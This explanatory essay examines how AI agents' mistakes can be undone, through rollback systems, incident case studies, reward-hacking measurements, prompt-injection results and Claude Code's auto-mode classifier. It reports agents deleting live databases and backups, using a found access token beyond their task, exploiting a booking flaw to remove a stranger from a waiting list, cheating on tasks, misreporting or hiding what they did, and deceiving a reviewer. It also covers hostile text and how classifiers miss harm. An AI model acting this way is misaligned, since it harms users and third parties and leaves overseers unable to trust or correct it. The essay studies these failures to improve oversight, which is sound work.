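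In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much Git can miss. They scripted five ways for an agent to damage a project, tried four methods of reversing the damage, and checked whether the work could then continue. One method was their own system, also called Cordon, which keeps an agent's changes in a separate copy until the task passes its checks.

| Method | File differences left behind (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
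|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands put back the tracked files but left new ones that the agent had created. Adding the clean command deletes those files, but recovery still failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Chen and colleagues chose which failures to test, so the results show what Git can fail to undo but give little evidence of how often that happens.

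An agent can also damage the saved history. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in old commits that no branch points to. If the agent cleans the history first, it permanently destroys the work.

A snapshot saves a whole disk at one moment, including files that Git doesn't track. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), common kinds of disk snapshot take 10 to 100 milliseconds to make and at most about a second to restore, so a system could take one before every action that changes something. Disk snapshots restore files but not running programs, so a half-finished calculation has to start again. One common kind of virtual-machine snapshot does restore running programs, but the disk has to be handled separately.

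An agent in an isolated test environment works on a copy of the system, and someone inspects the result before applying it to the real one. If the agent wrecks the copy, they delete it and make another, so nothing has to be undone. This protects the real system only if the agent can't reach it from the copy.

Staged release limits the damage from an error that gets past testing. A company might give a new version of its software to 1% of its customers, watch for trouble, and switch them back to the old version if it finds any. Switching back restores the old program but doesn't repair any data the new one corrupted.

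Once an action has reached somebody else, it can only be offset by a compensating action, which doesn't erase the original. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email. The refund only returns the money, and the seat may have gone to someone else by the time the traveller wants it back. The agent's owner also can't control whether the airline gives refunds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recent recovery systems and concludes that they all depend on the outside provider once an action has taken effect there.

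### Local files, shared systems and the outside world

How much these methods help depends on where an action takes effect. Local files are the easiest case. Even if an agent completely ruins one person's copy of a project, that person loses only the work done since the last saved version. The fourth condition therefore mostly fails for this kind of work, as long as a person or a program saved a version.

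Shared systems with backups, such as a company's customer database, are harder to restore because going back to a backup also removes whatever other people have done since. If a shop takes 40 orders an hour and returns to a copy from six hours ago, its staff have to find and re-enter 240 orders. Undoing one agent's work can also remove another's. *ACRFence* (2026), which surveyed 12 agent frameworks, lists reports that the undo function in the code editor Cursor also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

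Effects on the outside world include sent messages, payments and leaked secrets. People can refund a payment or send a correction, but they can't make a recipient forget an email. Replacing a leaked password stops anyone from using it again but doesn't retrieve data already copied with it. The fourth condition therefore holds, at least in part, for these actions, as it does for a car.

In all these places, an error can be undone only if someone notices it, a saved state exists beyond the agent's reach, and nobody has acted on the result yet.

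Silent errors are the hardest to notice, and companies don't keep backups forever. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and takes 72 days to find a corrupted record, every backup it still has will contain the corruption.

An error can become permanent once someone acts on it, even if the file containing it is easy to restore. If an agent enters the wrong price in a quotation and a customer accepts it, correcting the quotation doesn't cancel the sale.

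### Two deleted databases and a waiting list

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin first repeated the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database, then wrote that "the rollback did work".

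The saved state had existed all along. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin risked losing his data for good mainly because he had asked the agent whether he could get it back. Someone who took its answer as final might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback and an automatic separation between development and live databases, so that an agent's experiments would no longer affect real data.

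The second deletion is a better test of the trap because the agent also destroyed the backups. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one request to Railway, its hosting provider.

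Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credentials problem. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it then searched local files, found an access token with broad powers, and used it to delete a storage volume without any confirmation step. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautions that some of these details come from the agent's own explanation.

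PocketOS had a test environment and backups, but the agent could reach the live system from the test environment and delete the backups with the same request that deleted the data. Nine seconds is more than three times as long as an average driver needs to take over, but a supervisor probably couldn't have used that time, because the agent sent a single request and interrupting the agent would not have recalled it.

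Railway eventually recovered the data, so a copy must have survived somewhere the agent's request didn't touch. Railway also added a delay before deletions take effect. This gives a careless supervisor time to notice a missing database, which is much easier than spotting the command that is about to delete it. But recovering the data could not undo the many hours customers had already spent without a working system. Crane's account of the episode covers 30 hours.

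In the third case, the loss was much smaller. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man had his AI assistant book gym classes, and it used a security flaw to book them months beyond the normal limit. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's place, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and removed them.

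When he asked the agent to reverse this, it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back," according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Information Age adds that the agent blamed the system's authorisation rules. The flaw evidently let an outsider cancel a booking but not make one in another person's name. An agent may therefore be able to cause damage that it lacks the access to repair.

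The story rests largely on the man's account and his messages with the agent, and neither Anthropic nor the software's developer responded to Engadget's request for comment. The agent might also have been wrong about what it could do, as Replit's agent was. If it was right, it and its owner couldn't undo the removal, but the gym's staff could presumably have put the person back if someone had told them before the class began.

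### How many actions are irreversible?

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It had Claude classify, from context, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

That average would add up quickly over a long task. If an agent makes 200 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the expected number of irreversible actions is

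200 × 0.008 = 1.6

and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

or about 80%.

Real calls are not independent, because what an agent does next depends on its job and on what it has just done. An agent that tidies code may make thousands of calls without sending anything, while one that answers customers' emails sends a message every few calls. Suppose 4% of agents send messages, which make up a fifth of their calls, and the other 96% do nothing irreversible. On average, 0.8% of calls are still irreversible, or 1.6 in every 200. But only about 4% of the 200-call tasks contain any irreversible actions, and those contain about 40 each. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent, although the 0.8% average may be about right across all of them.

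The 0.8% figure is uncertain. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the most dangerous-looking calls came from safety tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit dozens of files in a row. Sampling individual calls gives such long tasks extra weight. Agents that work more in sales or finance would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

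Claude also judged each call without seeing the longer sequence it belonged to or, in most cases, how the customer had set up its systems, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Whether a deletion is permanent, for example, depends on whether a backup exists and who can delete it, and PocketOS's founder seems to have learned this about the company's data only after the deletion.

Most irreversible actions are not mistakes. A customer-service agent is supposed to email customers, and most of its emails will not need to be taken back. The figure shows how often an error could not be undone if the agent made one at that point, not how often agents do permanent damage.

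If few of an agent's actions are irreversible, designers could have it stop for approval only before those. Its supervisor would then answer one or two prompts in an average run of 200 calls, instead of one for every call. The supervisor might still approve them carelessly, since Yan's participants did no better when they had fewer prompts.

### Systems that give agents an undo button

Until recently, researchers paid little attention to reversing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects on the outside world.

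Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind, a system that lets an agent undo changes to local files. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and project folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint. AgentRewind restores the conversation and files from that point, then adds a note on what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

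In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its files, including six that were deliberately broken for testing. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files to repair them. An agent that couldn't return to an earlier state made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before the mistake, recovered the original files and finished the task. It also kept its earlier repairs to the library, which an agent that restarted from scratch lost.

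AgentRewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also let the agent retry 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It recovered in 30% of them with AgentRewind and in 8% without it.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation but not the files, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents with no rewind. The rewound agents were presumably acting on outdated information about the project. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deleting the latest messages in a chat program does not undo file changes or requests the agent has already sent. A full rollback must also remove anything the agent wrote to its long-term memory during the failed attempt, or the agent may repeat the mistake in a later session.

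These results are of little use for judging errors that nobody notices, because whenever an agent submitted its work, the test program sent back the first requirement it had failed. AgentRewind also restores only the project folder, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can make its outside effects worse. Suppose an agent pays a bill, then crashes, and its owner restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but *ACRFence* explains that a language model may write a new number the second time, so the payment looks like a new one. None of the 12 frameworks in its survey guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

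A safer approach is to hold back actions that can't be undone until the rest of the task has succeeded. In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, the holiday agent makes its reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but the system queues the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In tests with 1,000 emails, it sent all 500 that it should have sent and none of the others.

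Atomix stood out less when tool calls failed at random. With failures injected at a rate of 30%, agents using it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Most alternatives managed between 0% and 7%, but replaying the task from a checkpoint worked in 16 of 30. The main advantage of Atomix is therefore that it stops premature emails and similar actions, which it can do only if someone has labelled them as irreversible in advance. It doesn't check whether a message is true or wise unless its users add a check for that. It would have let the false police tip through, because every step of submitting the form worked.

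Cordon also queues outside actions, but it examines the whole task before releasing them. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a server failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to the team on Slack. Each step looks reasonable, but the message could leak the key. Cordon records that the message came from the log and holds the message back.

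Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each contained a harmful action. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since they designed both Cordon and the tasks, real agents will probably find gaps that these tests didn't cover, particularly through tools whose effects Cordon can't observe.

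Cordon sometimes leaves the decision about a queued action to a person. In the runs where the approver always said yes, it requested approval 45 times in 45 tasks, and by then the agent had done most of the work that the approver needed to judge. This puts the approver in a much better position to decide than a developer facing the fiftieth permission prompt of the day, but an approver who says yes to everything will still allow the leaked key to be sent to Slack.

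## How often do agents make serious errors, and how bad can one be?

The trap's first condition is that serious errors become rare but do not disappear. Nobody has measured how often agents make serious errors in ordinary use, partly because many of those errors go unnoticed. The closest public figures are for how often agents cheat in tests. By that measure, some models may meet the condition and others clearly don't.

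### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, giving the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This cheating, usually called reward hacking, means satisfying whatever measures success without properly doing the job. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

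| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating the test could change the order of the top few models, but the gap between the best and worst is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

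A cheating rate differs from a rate of serious errors because it leaves out honest mistakes, such as running the right command in the wrong folder, and includes cheats that would do little harm. It also depends heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming benchmark. Gray Swan found a far lower rate for Anthropic's later models. Better training may explain some of the difference, but nobody can tell how much without running the same models on the same tasks.

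The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its hacking challenges. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did so neither more nor less often. AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends more on how its developer trains it than on its ability. If so, more capable agents won't necessarily cheat less, and a user can't infer from an agent's skill that its errors are rare.

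People disagree about how much minor cheating reveals about the risk of serious errors. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. In support, Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. That is a reason to worry about a model that cheats often, but it doesn't let us convert a cheating rate into a rate of serious errors, such as deleted databases.

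### Why reliable models are the ones that lull people

Suppose Gray Swan's rates held in everyday work and someone gave an agent 20 tasks a day. The agent would cheat about 12 or 13 times a day with the worst model, and about once every six days with the best. A user with the worst model would soon learn to check everything or would stop using the agent. A user with the best could easily go a week without finding anything wrong, and would have little reason to be looking closely when the agent did cheat. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since participants caught far more silent errors straight after a visible failure than after a correct task.

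But an error keeps a supervisor alert only if the supervisor notices it. The person who asked for more space in the shared store got it, and the agent didn't mention the other team's file, so the run would have looked like a success to that user. An agent that cheats in half its runs could therefore make its user as complacent as one that almost never cheats, provided that the cheating looks like finished work. People relax when they see few errors, but the errors they miss also do harm, so the worst case is an agent that fails often but rarely in ways they can see.

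None of this makes an unreliable model the safer choice. For a supervisor of the worst model to let through as few cheats as the best model commits with nobody watching, the catch rate would have to be

1 − 0.8/62.8 ≈ 98.7%

No study of people supervising agents has found a catch rate close to that. Users of the best models are the most likely to stop checking, but on these figures they would still have fewer undetected cheats for the same amount of work.

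### How much harm errors do in practice

Users' complaints give some idea of how severe agents' errors are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, with a language model's rating of the harm in each.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
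| Significant: a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five reports describe little or no lasting damage. The collection can't show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without incident. Nobody has verified the reports. The mix of severities could also be misleading in both directions, because people seldom post about trivial annoyances and can't post about errors they never noticed.

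Cheating makes up only 6.0% of the reports, compared with 43.4% for overeagerness and 17.2% for destructive actions. Some reports are counted in more than one category. Either users seldom notice cheating, or it is a small part of what goes wrong for them and Gray Swan's rates leave out most of the problem.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy estimated how much harm an action could do if it went wrong. Claude scored tool calls from Anthropic's public API from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a failure would have no consequences, and a high autonomy score means the agent seemed to be working independently of human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and mapped each group by its average scores.

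| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most uses were low in risk. Few were high in both risk and autonomy, a region Anthropic describes as "sparsely populated but not empty". One group in that region, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of disguised code for stealing access keys, much of which probably came from safety tests.

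The map is reassuring about the typical agent but much less so about the exceptions. Scores are averaged within each group, so one dangerous call among hundreds of safe ones has little effect on the result. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by a handful of companies would not appear. The scores are meant for comparing actions, so a 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading doesn't mean that a trader's possible losses are small.

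Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Its checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expects uses that are both risky and autonomous to become more common as agents spread beyond software engineering. The map also shows only where an error would do harm, not how often errors happen there.

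### Can a software error be worse than a crash?

A car crash mostly harms people at the scene. The 13 fatal frontal crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation killed 14 people. In the best-known agent accidents, such as the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, people lost data and working time, but nobody was injured. On that record, a typical serious error by an agent does less harm than a serious crash, but the worst possible agent error could do far more.

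Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years on self-driving at Tesla, compared software errors with driving errors in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that self-driving took so long to get from an impressive demonstration to a product because failures can do so much harm, and that failures in production software, which customers depend on, can too. A mistake there could expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He said much "vibe coding", in which people casually let AI write programs for them, doesn't carry this risk.

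Karpathy described the work of making such a system safe as a "march of nines", in which each step, such as going from 90% to 99% reliability or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He was talking about timelines, but this also matters for the trap because each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer, which leaves a supervisor with less to do while engineers are still working on the next one. If he is right, people could stop watching a system closely years before it is safe to run unsupervised.

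Patel raised several objections to the comparison with driving. People often explain the slow progress of self-driving by the high standard that cars have to meet: a human driver makes a mistake only every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding agent would be much harder to release if it, too, had to go seven years without a mistake. (The two figures don't fit together well, since 400,000 miles in seven years is about 57,000 miles a year, far more than most people drive.)

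Karpathy replied that a coding agent could very easily break an important system once every seven years. Patel then granted that this would happen much sooner in calendar time, because the agent writes code constantly. An agent that does a year of human work in a week would break an important system every seven weeks, even if it made serious errors as rarely per unit of work as a good driver does.

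Patel's other objections have more to do with how fast agents will spread than with how much their failures cost:

- Self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy doubted how much really comes free, since the models still had many gaps.
- A car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model that drives it. An agent doing office work can usually take longer. Karpathy roughly agreed, but expected some limits on speed once people used agents on a large scale.
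- Another copy of a model costs far less to run than another car costs to build. Karpathy accepted this too, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical.

Patel is right that these differences make agents easier to deploy, but they don't make a leaked database any less harmful. Easy copying may increase the harm, because a flawed agent can spread as easily as a good one.

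Karpathy is more convincing about the worst case than about the usual one. He said that any mistake in production code leads to a security vulnerability "or something like that", which is too strong, since many bugs only misplace a button or slow down a page. His exception for casual coding also needs a limit, because the possible harm depends on what the agent can access, whatever its user's reasons for coding. An agent working on a hobby project on a spare laptop can fail harmlessly, but not if it has the password to a live database.

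The possibility of a rare catastrophe also makes the average harm hard to estimate. Suppose that 9,999 errors in 10,000 cost $100 each and one costs $10 million. The average is then about $1,100, and about 91% of it comes from the $10 million error. Someone who has seen 1,000 errors has about a 90% chance of having seen only $100 ones, and would then estimate the average at $100. A company's record of small accidents can therefore be accurate and still badly understate its risk. The average is easier to estimate for car crashes, because there are millions of them to count and one car can do only so much damage.

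Karpathy's view of agents' abilities is out of date. In the same interview he said that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee or intern, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Agents are also much more widely used. According to Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. His point about the harm failures can do never depended on agents being weak, and it has become more pressing because agents that work get access to more important systems.

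### One flaw in many copies

Copies of an agent may all make the same mistake at the same moment, which human drivers seldom do. Suppose that 1,000 people each make a certain serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently. Together they make about one a day, so their colleagues get regular practice at spotting and fixing it. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent share a flaw that shows up only under conditions that arise on one day in 1,000. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together, on average once every nearly three years. This is especially bad for supervisors, who get no practice between failures and then have too many to handle at once.

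Cars share software too, which is why Tesla had to recall about two million of them at once. But most flaws in driving software cause a crash only when a car meets a situation on the road that triggers them. Copies of an agent can all run into the same faulty instruction or changed web page within minutes.

Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

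Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no record to copy from, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid told agents that passing the tests was enough, which invites cheating, so the rates may be lower where the instructions are stricter. Still, a supervisor who rejects one agent's bad work can't assume that other agents won't copy it.

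METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a real incident. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during testing contacted one another, and that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

### Hostile text

An agent's error rate also depends on whether somebody is trying to mislead it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines an indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a document, support ticket or web page. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

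Karpathy asked in the interview what the software equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Hostile text is a good candidate, but it is more dangerous because it can reach agents anywhere in the world and make them act. Someone has to place a cone in person, and it usually stops the car.

The models that cheat least aren't necessarily the best at resisting hidden instructions. On Gray Swan's test of these attacks, Faisal reports, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they had cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently with up to 15 attempts allowed.

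A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection, because attackers can keep trying. In a November 2026 Gray Swan competition to break models' safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 for an even chance of success. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave under attack.

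### Misleading accounts

A supervisor who can't follow every action will often ask the agent what it did. When AISI asked models whether they had taken any suspicious or prohibited actions, the models didn't reliably admit to the cheating that AISI had detected, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is no easier for a supervisor to detect than a lie, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming an intention to deceive.

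Reading a model's written reasoning helps only a little more, because the models often cheated without mentioning it there. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI's figures probably understate the problem, since the automated monitor that searched for cheating may have missed some.

People can still recognize a misleading account. In a 2026 test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to deceive a human reviewer into approving its work. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

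A driver can look through the windscreen and see a lorry, whatever the car's display shows. Many supervisors of agents have no such separate view. If they read only the agent's summary, they have to open the files, the logs or the live system to check what happened. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he found out this was wrong only because the rollback worked.

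## Does an automated check work better than the human at the prompt?

An automated check is a separate model or program that reviews each agent action and allows or blocks it. It doesn't get tired, and it can judge the command itself instead of the agent's description of it. The check in Claude Code's auto mode did far better than people on the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence from real work is weaker, and independent tests have found kinds of harm that the check often misses.

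### How auto mode handles one action

Suppose Claude Code proposes a shell command that deletes old branches of a project. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule applies, most file reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including this command, goes to the reviewing model, called the classifier.

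The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, the second reasons through the case and decides. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output because hostile text usually arrives there.

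When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. The agent may then try something else or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Once the user approves the action at the prompt, auto mode resumes.

The classifier also takes account of limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Anthropic warns that these limits can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue thought this was how her email agent lost its instruction to wait. A rule in the settings that forbids the action isn't lost when the conversation is shortened.

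Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

### What people add to the classifier

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the classifier caught a command that the tester missed, and the reverse.

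| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

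A developer might add more than a hired tester, because a developer knows what the project is for and which files matter. The experiment couldn't measure that advantage.

A high catch rate is also of little use if the check blocks too much harmless work. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick first stage by itself would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 20 times as many as the full system.

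In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite other people's work.

Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research look for weaknesses in the classifier using artificial attacks. After Anthropic revised it, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary work, since these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The project took two weeks, and there is no comparable way to make every tired developer more careful.

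### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from May and June 2026, before auto mode was the default. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

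These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. They don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, and comparing them could mislead if the system flagged manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The system might flag auto mode sessions more often if, for instance, blocked commands look alarming in the records.

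Users also chose their own mode. Some, like Chad Kunsman at Gusto, go back to manual approval for risky work. Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou at Nuro does so when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the risky work. But auto mode could also bias the comparison in the other direction, because it lets an agent do more in one session, which gives it more chances to cause harm.

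Using a model to grade the sessions may also have biased the comparison in the classifier's favour. The classifier's typical mistake is to treat the user as having agreed to something when they hadn't, and the grader had to make much the same judgement. If the grader made the same mistakes, it would have missed some of the harm that the classifier let through. It was probably less likely to miss harm in manual sessions, because no model had already let that harm through.

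The difference in serious harm is also smaller than the experiment would predict. The testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, but serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in the manual sessions. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, or the classifier may be worse at catching real mistakes than clearly dangerous commands. The production data support auto mode, but they can't show how much harm it prevents.

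### The comparison with emergency braking

The closest equivalent to an automated check in a car is automatic emergency braking. It acts without the driver's approval, doesn't depend on the driver's attention, and does nothing on most journeys. The evidence for it is also better than the evidence for partial automation, in which the car steers while the driver watches. The benefits of emergency braking appear in crash and insurance records, while Cicchino found no added benefit from partial automation.

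That makes an automated check for agents reasonable, but there are two important differences. Emergency braking backs up a driver who is still supposed to brake, while auto mode replaces the person at the prompt. Auto mode's classifier also has to judge both the danger and the user's intentions, because deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for, whereas a stopped lorry is a hazard whatever the driver wants.

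Researchers have no equivalent of crash records for agents, but in *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks with a hidden risk, such as leaking a password. The agent caused the harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, a reduction of about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two arrangements ran in different software. The researchers also used models from companies other than Anthropic as both the agent and the classifier, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

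### What the classifier can't read

One reason for the modest benefit is that a command's text may not show what it does. The command "make clean" runs the instructions in a project's build file, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked for an ordinary command, but the tool that command ran also destroyed a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. A person at a prompt would have the same difficulty, as with the request to run setup.py.

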